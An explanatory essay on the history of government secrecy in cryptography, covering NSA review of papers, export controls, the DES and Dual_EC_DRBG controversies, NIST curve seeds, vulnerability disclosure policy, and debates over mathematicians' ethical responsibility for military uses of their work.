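The American Council on Education responded to Inman's appeal by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so most of its members had to take the NSA's account of the danger on trust. They rejected compulsory prepublication review, in which authors would have had to submit their papers to the agency before publishing them. In early 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial that worked like this:

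1. An author sends a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes or delay that it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the advice.

Davida was a member and wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also argued that open research would benefit the public more than it would harm the NSA. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

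Accounts of the trial differ. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and thought that two had implications for national security. Landau gives 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Pierce says that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, which seems too strong. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a considerable share, though MIT already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography papers. But the results give little support to the fear that open research contained many dangerous secrets.

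The NSA worried more about a single "blockbuster" paper that might slip through while a journal's referees were reading it, and a voluntary scheme offered no protection against that. In 1989, after the NSA objected, Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, a pioneer of public-key cryptography. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

A secrecy order in 1987 again covered work that people had already read. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had found a practical way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In a simplified version, Alice identifies herself to a bank by showing that she knows a secret number *s*, whose square modulo *n* is public. In each round she picks a random number *r* and sends the bank its square modulo *n*. The bank then asks for either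 *r* or *r* × *s*, and checks the answer by squaring it. It cannot work out *s* from either answer alone. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, so her chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

The three applied for an American patent in July 1986. On 6 January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order and told them to warn every American who had seen the work. By then the three had presented it at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, and at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. Colleagues protested and the government lifted the order. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, thinks the NSA itself probably stepped in to help the three.

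### Export controls in the 1990s

By 1990 anyone could read about strong encryption in a library, and the government was now trying to keep it out of products sold abroad. Encryption software was still on the Munitions List. From 1992 companies could get quick export approval for mass-market programs if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a version with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the foreign version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers.

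US export rules treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a textbook that contained source code (programs in the form that people write and read) for several ciphers, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. The next year MIT Press published the code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book that people abroad could buy and scan.

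In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher called Snuffle. The rules did not restrict hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, scrambled string that programmers use to detect tampering. To make a point about the rules, Bernstein showed that a short program could turn such a function into a cipher. The program hashes the key together with the text encrypted so far, adds the result to the next part of the message, and repeats. The recipient, who has the same key, computes the same hashes and subtracts them.

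The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition. After Bernstein sued in 1995, the department gave up its claim over his paper but not over his source code. In *Bernstein v. United States*, District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority held that cryptographers express ideas in code much as mathematicians do in equations, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm time limit and did not allow proper court review. The Justice Department had found similar faults in 1978. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, and so more like a device than an essay.

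The ruling never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it that autumn to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against work like Bernstein's. A different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

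The government relaxed the controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less strict rules. It also allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to develop products whose keys the authorities could recover. In July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government dropped the key recovery condition by the end of that year. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length in most countries after a single review, and people could put source code on the internet if they notified the government.

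The court cases probably helped loosen the export rules, as did pressure from software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, reports that the NSA also changed its mind and supported looser rules in the late 1990s because it had come to see secure private communications as a matter of national security.

The controls kept strong encryption out of many foreign products for most of a decade, but it is hard to say how much intelligence this preserved. Most internet traffic remained unencrypted long after the controls ended, mainly because few customers asked for encryption. Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010. The weak "export" settings also remained available after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers attacked the 512-bit primes used by these settings, when about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were still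 vulnerable, in the United States as well as abroad.

### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, officials also used the export rules against other sciences. In August 1982, threats of penalties forced the removal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported on such conflicts that year. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country's technology and security. It accepted restrictions, however, on a small grey area of unclassified work with direct military uses.

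President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, largely removed the grey area between open and classified research. It stated that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted", and that if national security required control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency was supposed to decide before awarding the money whether to classify a project, so that researchers would know the terms in advance.

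The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so again in 2010. Today's export rules base their exemption for fundamental research on the same definition. But the directive is presidential policy, so a president can revoke it without Congress, and any conflicting statute overrides it. It also excludes proprietary research, so it doesn't protect mathematics that a company keeps to itself. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that the NSA is now considering controls that would test the policy, including a first look at significant cryptographic discoveries made with AI.

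### How much time did secrecy buy?

| What the government held back | Means | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman's cipher machine of 1933 | Secrecy order | 67 years |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Classification | 6 years for the idea, about 3½ for RSA |
| Nicolai's voice scrambler | Secrecy order | Nearly 6 months |
| Davida's device | Secrecy order | 8 weeks at most |
| Zero-knowledge identification | Secrecy order | None, as it was already public |
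| Academic papers from 1981 | Voluntary review | Minor changes to two papers |
| Strong encryption in exported software | Licences | Most of a decade for products, none for the mathematics |

The longest-kept secret was a machine, which the government could keep in guarded rooms. Attacks on ciphers have also stayed secret for long periods. IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1975, about fifteen years before academics published it. In both cases, few outsiders were working on the subject when the secret began. Once universities had taken up cryptography, results that outsiders had discovered for themselves stayed secret for months at best. Landau pointed out in the 1980s that restrictions in one country do not stop researchers in another.

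A few years of secrecy can still be valuable, because an agency cannot quickly replace its cipher equipment when someone publishes an attack. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the government was still using some cipher equipment from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. But secrecy about good ciphers leaves civilians exposed. According to Landau, the Soviet Union used information from unencrypted telephone calls to the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973.

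The best argument for secrecy applies to flaws in systems that people already use. In early 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated RSA primes with a hidden pattern, which made the keys much easier to factor. The researchers told Infineon in February and waited until October to announce the flaw. Estonia, which had about 750,000 identity cards with the faulty chips, learned of the flaw in August and had prepared a replacement by the time it suspended the old certificates in November. Earlier publication would have helped criminals before Estonia could protect its citizens.

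This delay lasted eight months and had an agreed end, and the people who could repair the system knew about the flaw. An intelligence agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell those who could fix it. If it stays silent, users have no time to prepare and remain exposed to anyone else who finds the same mathematics.

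## What happens when a codebreaking agency helps set public standards?

The NSA gains when foreigners use weak codes, but it is also responsible for keeping US government communications secure. These aims were easier to reconcile when each country built its own cipher machines. They conflict when everyone uses the same standards, because a weakness that lets the agency read a foreign ministry's messages also exposes an American bank. NIST has far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, and the law requires it to consult the agency.

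Intelligence officials would most like a weakness that only they can exploit, which they call NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". A weakness can qualify because exploiting it takes either resources or a secret that nobody else has.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for designs for a cipher to protect unclassified government data and commercial data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks around the world used it for more than two decades.

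DES had a 56-bit key. In an internal NSA history that the agency later released, Thomas Johnson wrote that IBM had wanted 64 bits and the NSA 48, and that they compromised. Using 56 bits instead of 64 cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about half a day. Few organisations apart from the NSA would have paid that much, but the NSA had lost this advantage by the time the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a much cheaper machine in 1998.

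Critics worried even more about the S-boxes, eight small tables at the centre of the cipher, because IBM would not explain how it had chosen them. Some suspected that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in them. The S-boxes protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990 but IBM had discovered by 1974.

The attack compares the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round adds key bits to message bits without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, and looks up the results in the S-boxes, tables that turn six bits into four. The same key bits go into both messages, so they cancel out and leave the difference unchanged. Only the S-boxes make the difference hard to follow. In the first S-box, one input difference leads to a certain output difference for 16 of the 64 possible inputs,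 whereas an even table would give 4.

An attacker links likely differences from round to round. Biham and Shamir's best pattern survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts, and their attack works only if it survives six times in a row. Since 234⁶ is about 2⁴⁷, the attacker must persuade the victim to encrypt roughly that many messages, or about a petabyte of text. When the pattern survives, the final round reveals part of the key. Trying every key is easier in practice. But with randomly chosen S-boxes, Biham and Shamir needed only about two million messages.

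Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had chosen the S-boxes to resist this attack and had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because the technique worked against many other ciphers. The extent of the NSA's contribution is less clear. Johnson's history says the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, but Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, insisted that IBM had designed the whole cipher itself. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

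The NSA therefore seems to have wanted a cipher whose only weakness was its key length, which the agency could exploit by outspending others. Its knowledge also had limits. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about 2⁴³ messages and does not require the attacker to choose them. Coppersmith's list of design criteria includes no defence against it.

NIST held an open international competition to choose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, and in 2000 selected a design by two Belgians. The NSA later approved it for protecting top-secret information.

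### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. They usually take a small amount of true randomness and stretch it with a deterministic generator, which keeps a secret internal state and updates it after every output. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later output. In 2006 NIST standardised four such generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve.

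If the state is *s*, the generator outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* and takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its new state. Someone who sees the output but knows only *P* and *Q* has to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find *s*. But whoever chose the points may know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, which would let them skip this problem.

For example, on the 19-point curve used earlier to explain Diffie–Hellman, with *P* = (5, 1), the designer could pick *d* = 5 and publish *Q* = 4*P* = (3, 1). Since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves remainder 1 modulo 19, *P* = 5*Q*. The demonstration program in *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* chooses its points in the same way, with a 256-bit *d*.

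1. The generator's state is 8. It computes 8*Q* = (16, 4) and outputs 16.
2. It computes 8*P* = (13, 7), so its new state is 13.
3. The designer sees the output 16 and finds the two points on the curve with that *x*-coordinate, (16, 4) and (16, 13).
4. Multiplying them by 5 gives (13, 7) and (13, 10). Both have *x*-coordinate 13, which is the new state.
5. The designer computes 13*Q* = (9, 1) and knows that the next output will be 9.

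This works because 5 × 8*Q* is the same as 8 × 5*Q*, or 8*P*. The real generator withheld 16 of the 256 bits of each *x*-coordinate, so the designer would have to try 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. The output is often easy to obtain, since two computers setting up a secure web connection send each other random numbers unencrypted before they generate their secret keys.

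An outsider who wants *d* has to solve the discrete logarithm problem for *P* and *Q*. The backdoor therefore fits the NOBUS description, as long as nobody steals *d* or replaces *Q*.

### From warning to withdrawal

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this weakness in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of planting it, and they suggested generating a new random *Q* for each use. The standard let users choose their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to obtain government certification. Cryptographers already knew that the generator was far slower than the alternatives and produced slightly biased output, and many assumed that nobody would use it.

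RSA Security, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded, made the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit it sold to software developers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the company had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening its products.

That September, newspapers had published documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme that cost $250 million a year. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) quotes the programme's aims, among them to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. In a leaked memo quoted by the *New York Times*, the agency described how it had become the "sole editor" of a standard.

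Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2015 it completed a revised standard that left the generator out. A panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. President Barack Obama's review group proposed moving the NSA's defensive side into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and codebreaking directorates.

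There is no direct proof that the NSA knew *d*, because nobody outside the agency has produced it, but it is very likely that there was a backdoor. The agency supplied the points without explaining them, the leaked documents describe an effort of this kind, and no one has offered a good technical reason for preferring such a slow generator. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former research director of the NSA, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 talk regrettable, though he did not admit to a backdoor.

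Juniper Networks used the generator in its NetScreen firewalls, which encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 it announced finding unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers, including Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green, worked out what had happened. Juniper had chosen its own *Q* and passed the output through a second generator that should have hidden it, but a programming error caused the software to skip this step. In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's systems and replaced *Q* with a point of their own, after which they could presumably decrypt the firewalls' traffic.

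Juniper attributed the intrusion to an unnamed foreign government. The intruders changed one constant in a product that was otherwise ready for a backdoor, so they did not need to know the NSA's secret. Such a change is hard to notice because one random-looking point looks much like another. Anyone relying on NOBUS has to assume that no one will make it.

### The seeds behind NIST's curves

After Snowden's disclosures, people also became more suspicious of the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) gives their equation as *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* modulo a prime. The NSA produced each *b* by passing a number called a seed through a hash function. Nobody can run a hash backwards to find a seed for a chosen *b*, so this was supposed to show that the agency had not picked the curve it wanted.

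The seeds themselves, however, had no explanation. If one curve in a billion had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a billion seeds and published one that led to a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses this kind of sabotage by a central authority it calls Jerry. Jerry Solinas was the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds. He told Daniel Bernstein that he had hashed a humorous English message but no longer remembered the words. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best recollection was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and amateurs searched for the phrase without success.

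In October 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models took less than half an hour to find how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had been generated. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that they came from *drand48*, an ordinary random number generator found on many computers, and not from a phrase. The original program gave *drand48* the current time and tried each successive group of 20 bytes as a seed until it got a suitable curve. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds.

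This leaves little room for manipulation. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a hypothetical method of sabotage that needed 70 bits. About half of the suitable seeds are missing from the published list for unknown reasons, but allowing for 16 curves per second more than covers this gap.

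A weakness common enough to find among a billion curves would also have had to go unnoticed by every other researcher for more than 25 years. Valsorda credits Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes with a similar argument from 2015, before anyone knew the origin of the seeds. The discovery therefore makes a backdoor in these particular curves much less plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the NSA knew an attack that works on all curves of the same size. In October Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, he concluded that both P-256 and Curve25519 were probably much weaker than people had thought.

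### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Agencies also find flaws that nobody planted. Since about 2010 the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or exploit it. ("Equities" are different departments' interests in the decision.) Rules published in November 2017 set out the steps.

1. An agency that finds a flaw not publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
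2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. Those with an interest try to agree. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether the manufacturer can repair it and what intelligence it could provide.
4. If they disagree, a board decides by majority vote. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the departments of Commerce, State and Homeland Security.
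5. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally informs the manufacturer within seven working days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

In January 2020 the NSA disclosed a serious mathematical mistake in Windows. An elliptic-curve public key is an agreed base point multiplied by a secret number. Windows checked that a certificate contained a trusted public key, but not that it used the agreed base point. A forger could therefore declare the trusted key to be the base point and use 1 as the secret number. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

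The agency was much slower to disclose the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attackers exploited in 2017. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool it used to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many hospitals and companies had not installed it.

Critics object that the NSA runs the secretariat for a process meant to restrain it, and that agencies can avoid review by buying information about a flaw under an agreement that forbids disclosure. The public also gets little information. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret, but did not reveal how many it still held. The NSA has claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws it finds, without saying how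 long it uses them first. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that "the scales are tilted" in this process.

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends a good deal on how often someone else finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of secret flaws each year. At that rate, three-quarters would still be secret after five years, and disclosing them would protect few people. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent that same year, which would leave well under half still secret after five years. Both estimates concern software, and both are older than the AI systems that now search for flaws. If these systems make rediscovery much more frequent, the case for secrecy weakens.

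The process also suits mathematical discoveries poorly, because it relies on a manufacturer being able to repair the product, as Microsoft did. When someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem underlying a standard, there may be no way to repair it, and replacing the standard everywhere can take many years. Disclosure could help attackers throughout that time.

### Did the NSA already know about the weaknesses reported in 2026?

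In December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, as McLaughlin and Martin reported in *NSA says AI labs have discovered vulnerabilities in encryption tools* (2026). Officials have not named the systems, but several experts infer that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected. Parekh's *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as calling the weaknesses "previously unknown", but journalists cannot see the NSA's classified research and so cannot tell whether the agency already knew of them. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports the two companies' description of the weaknesses. That description is true of any mathematical weakness, whether or not anyone knows about it.

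Wang argues that the agency has known since 2015 at the latest. His best evidence is a sudden change in its advice. In 2005 it had urged industry to move to elliptic curves, as Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008) recount. In August 2015 it told suppliers who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods. It also dropped P-256 from the list of methods approved for classified information, kept the larger P-384 and restored RSA. Under the new list, elliptic curves had to provide 192 bits of security, but RSA only 128.

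The NSA attributed the change to progress towards quantum computers. Wang finds this unconvincing, because a quantum computer would break RSA too, and nobody was close to building a large enough one in 2015. The change puzzled other specialists at the time, and Koblitz and Menezes examined several theories about it in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. But there are innocent explanations. The earlier list had allowed P-256 only up to secret and required P-384 for top secret, so a single list for all levels would naturally keep the larger curve. The NSA also said that older systems would remain in use longer than it had planned, and restoring RSA spared their owners from replacing them twice.

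Wang's other arguments are weaker. He asks how the agency could be confident in 2026 that a new attack would not soon reach P-384 unless it had studied the attack for years. But the NSA offers P-384 only as a stopgap, and its experts could have estimated fairly quickly how much computation an attack on larger curves would take. Wang also points out that the NSA and GCHQ resisted hybrid systems, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both. He suggests they may have known the curve added nothing. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA now accepts a hybrid that uses Curve25519 because it is the quickest upgrade available, and he thinks this supports the agency's earlier claim that it objected only to the added complexity.

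If Wang is right, the NSA protected classified systems in 2015 and left American companies and much of the civilian government using P-256 for another eleven years. Its handling of Dual_EC_DRBG shows that it might accept such a risk. But outsiders have often misread the agency. They were wrong about the S-boxes in DES, which took 17 years to find out, and almost certainly wrong about the curve seeds, which took 26. They were right about Dual_EC_DRBG, where Shumow and Ferguson could show exactly how a backdoor would work. Nobody has yet published the elliptic-curve attack, so no one can check whether it fits what the NSA did in 2015.

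Soghoian writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency knew. Publishing the attack would at least provide better evidence. Wang's theory would gain support if the attack used mathematics available before 2015 and was barely practical at 256 bits but hopeless at 384. The theory would be weaker if the attack depended on theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, although the NSA's mathematicians could have proved them first.

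## Are mathematicians responsible for what states do with their work?

Whoever chose the points for Dual_EC_DRBG knew a good deal about elliptic curves, and had presumably learned it from university mathematicians who had nothing to do with the scheme. Other academics had reviewed grant applications for the NSA, printed its job advertisements or proved theorems that its staff found useful. If there was a backdoor, most people would hold its designer responsible, but mathematicians disagree about whether the teachers and other academics share that responsibility. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup think mathematicians discuss military uses of their subject much less than physicists, chemists and biologists do. Most exceptions have followed a political shock, such as the Vietnam War, when the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed an appeal against war work in January 1968, or Snowden's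 leaks in 2013.

### "It's just math"

A theorem is neither good nor bad, as many mathematicians say. Euler's result on remainders is equally true for a hospital and for a gang that encrypts the hospital's files. These mathematicians also say that responsibility belongs to whoever uses the theorem, but mathematicians can themselves be responsible for what they do, including publishing, teaching, taking money and accepting jobs.

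A more careful defence is that mathematicians cannot foresee how others will use their work. It fully excuses Euler but does little to excuse von Neumann, who knew exactly what his blast calculations were for. The difficult cases lie between these two, and several come from category theory, a very abstract study of structures and the maps between them.

In 2020 Jade Master, a category theorist at the University of California, Riverside, published *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, an attack on the defence that mathematics is neutral. Tom Leinster (2020) summarised its four points in a blog post of the same name: the US Defense Department wants access to mathematicians' community as well as their results; no mathematics is too abstract for it to use; it wants its presence to seem normal; and it will lie.

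The discussion under the post produced some evidence on the second point. In 2014 the Air Force gave $7.5 million to a team working on homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics that suits computer-checked proofs. Three years later an Army funding notice described the theory as "of significant interest in military applications". Steve Huntsman, a mathematician at a defence contractor, called Master's article naive and said the category theorists' ideas were still far too immature to use. But he also said that officials fund open research while a parallel effort, usually unadvertised, is made to work out what it might be good for. He said this very rarely leads to something the military uses. His account supports Master's point about abstraction, though he denied that anyone lies.

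John Baez, another category theorist at Riverside, described in the same discussion how hard it can be to predict how even one's own project will be used. He had joined a DARPA project partly because it began with a harmless problem, how to rescue sailors who fall overboard in a yacht race. The project later shifted its focus to combat search and rescue. Baez left, partly because he was uncomfortable and partly because the sponsors wanted quick results from ideas that were not ready.

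Steve Awodey, who led the homotopy type theory team, argued instead that mathematics is valuable enough to justify taking money from anywhere, even a morally suspect source, because a good theorem will outlast the politics of its time. He thereby gave up the claim of neutrality, since he accepted that there was a moral drawback and argued that the theorem outweighed it. Another participant asked those who still claimed neutrality whether they would present pure category theory at a conference sponsored by the North Korean military. Anyone who hesitates accepts that the sponsor matters as well as the mathematics.

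The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project tries to teach students to notice such questions. It grew out of a nine-minute talk that Chiodo gave after a lecture in October 2015, on the day of a careers fair, about whose hands students might be putting their skills into. In 2018 Chiodo and the historian of mathematics Piers Bursill-Hall described five levels of engagement, with examples added here from the dispute over the NSA:

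- Level 0 is the belief that there is no ethics in mathematics. At this level, a backdoor is a matter for politicians.
- Level 1 is recognising that mathematics itself raises ethical issues.
- Level 2 is speaking out to other mathematicians, for instance in a letter to the *Notices*.
- Level 3 is taking a seat "at the tables of power", as the outside experts who reviewed NIST's dealings with the NSA did.
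- Level 4 is calling out other people's bad mathematics, as Shumow and Ferguson did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

Roman Kossak (2025), in *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?*, places himself at Level 0, meaning that he cares about ethics but sees no issue in mathematics that general ethics does not already cover. He calls the project's picture of shy, unworldly mathematicians "cartoonish and false". The mathematicians he knew as a student in Warsaw in the 1970s were deeply involved in politics. The secret police watched the department, and informants enrolled as students. One lecturer taught a technical course in proof theory to the end of the semester for a single student, a known informant, after everyone else had dropped out.

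Kossak's examples are good evidence against the stereotype. They are weaker evidence that mathematicians have no special duties, because his colleagues opposed the government as citizens, and their mathematics gave them no particular knowledge of its wrongs. Shumow and Ferguson, by contrast, could see a danger that a lawyer or a voter could not. Everyone has a duty to tell the truth about a danger, but only someone with the right training could have known that the duty applied in this case.

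Kossak became interested in the project through remarks by Alexandre Borovik, a retired Manchester mathematician who rejects neutrality more sweepingly than the project does. Borovik (2026) calls *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* a manifesto and uses it to set out the moral choices a mathematician may face. According to Keith Devlin, in a column of the same title, Borovik argues that mathematics "was born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". The earliest written arithmetic did help Mesopotamian officials keep accounts of grain and labour, but origins five thousand years ago do little to settle whether a topologist today should accept an Air Force grant.

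### "Someone else will do it"

Late in 1946 a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of his wartime report on prediction. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that the only use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

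Wiener's refusal to share his report did not keep its contents from the missile builders. He pointed out in his letter that the researcher could ask the government, which owned the report, for a copy. Kolmogorov had already published much of the same theory, and Wiener's report soon came out as a book. The armed forces lost Wiener's help for the rest of his life, but others continued this kind of work. Kalman, for example, developed his filter partly with Air Force money.

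Alexander Grothendieck, probably the most influential algebraic geometer of the twentieth century, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, near Paris, around 1970 after discovering that it received military funding. He had other motives, and said in 1972 that the crisis of human survival made it seem folly to spend his energy on pure research. In *The Responsibility of the Scientist Today*, Master (2021) recommended to other category theorists a talk in which Grothendieck said that scientists must accept "a major part of the responsibility" for the dangers of modern technology.

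The institute survived Grothendieck's departure and remains one of the world's leading centres of mathematics. Huntsman compared him unfavourably with von Neumann, who worked with the military and helped to create computer science. Another participant in the 2020 discussion was glad that Grothendieck had left, because if he could put human lives before such mathematics, lesser mathematicians certainly could. Baez corrected the common story that Grothendieck left the institute to become a hermit. Grothendieck taught at Montpellier until 1988, wrote several more important works and disappeared from view only in 1991.

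These cases suggest that a single refusal rarely stops a project. How much difference it makes depends on who could replace the person refusing. If an agency ranks 200 applicants and offers jobs to the best ten, and the sixth turns it down, it hires the eleventh and loses only the difference in ability between the two. If it needs someone who knows both isogenies and an obscure theorem about abelian surfaces, there may be no one else to hire. The argument that someone else will do the work is therefore least convincing for the rare specialists whom agencies most want. It is also weaker when many people refuse together, which is one reason to refuse in public, as Wiener did.

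Public refusal can also work through politics. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, but the bomb was still ready the next summer. In 1955 he helped Bertrand Russell launch a manifesto against nuclear weapons. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway reports in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) that Rotblat credited the manifesto with helping to create the conditions for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Rotblat was not an impartial judge, but the manifesto clearly had more effect than his resignation.

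Refusing may be right even if it has no effect. A getaway driver is not excused because the gang had another driver waiting, since he still took part in the robbery. Similarly, a mathematician can decline to take part in something wrong without expecting to prevent it. The argument that someone else would do the work concerns only the effect of refusing, so a mathematician who accepts may still be complicit.

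### A duty to serve

All this assumes the work is wrong. Many mathematicians in government service think it is right, and Bletchley Park is their best example. If Turing and Welchman had refused on principle to work for a military power, more sailors would have drowned and Nazi Germany might have held out longer.

Devlin makes the modern case for helping the state from his own experience. In his column for the Mathematical Association of America, *How do you respond when you are asked to use your expertise* (2026), he recalls that British budget cuts had pushed him out of his university in the 1980s and that the United States had rescued his career. He had been an American citizen for about a year when terrorists attacked New York and Washington in September 2001. The NSA then funded a project to improve intelligence analysis and make a second such attack less likely, and a contractor invited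 him to join. He decided that saying "no" was "not neutral", because it would very slightly help the terrorists. He had developed the mathematics as pure research, and people were going to use it with or without him.

Devlin's reasoning also applies to people who have never worked on defence. He thinks that anyone who wants no part in developing weapons would have to give up mathematics. Other states will not give it up. He quotes Vladimir Putin, who said in October 2024 that Russians in combat describe modern warfare as a "war of mathematicians". On this view, mathematicians who avoid defence work leave the defence of their country to others while enjoying its protection.

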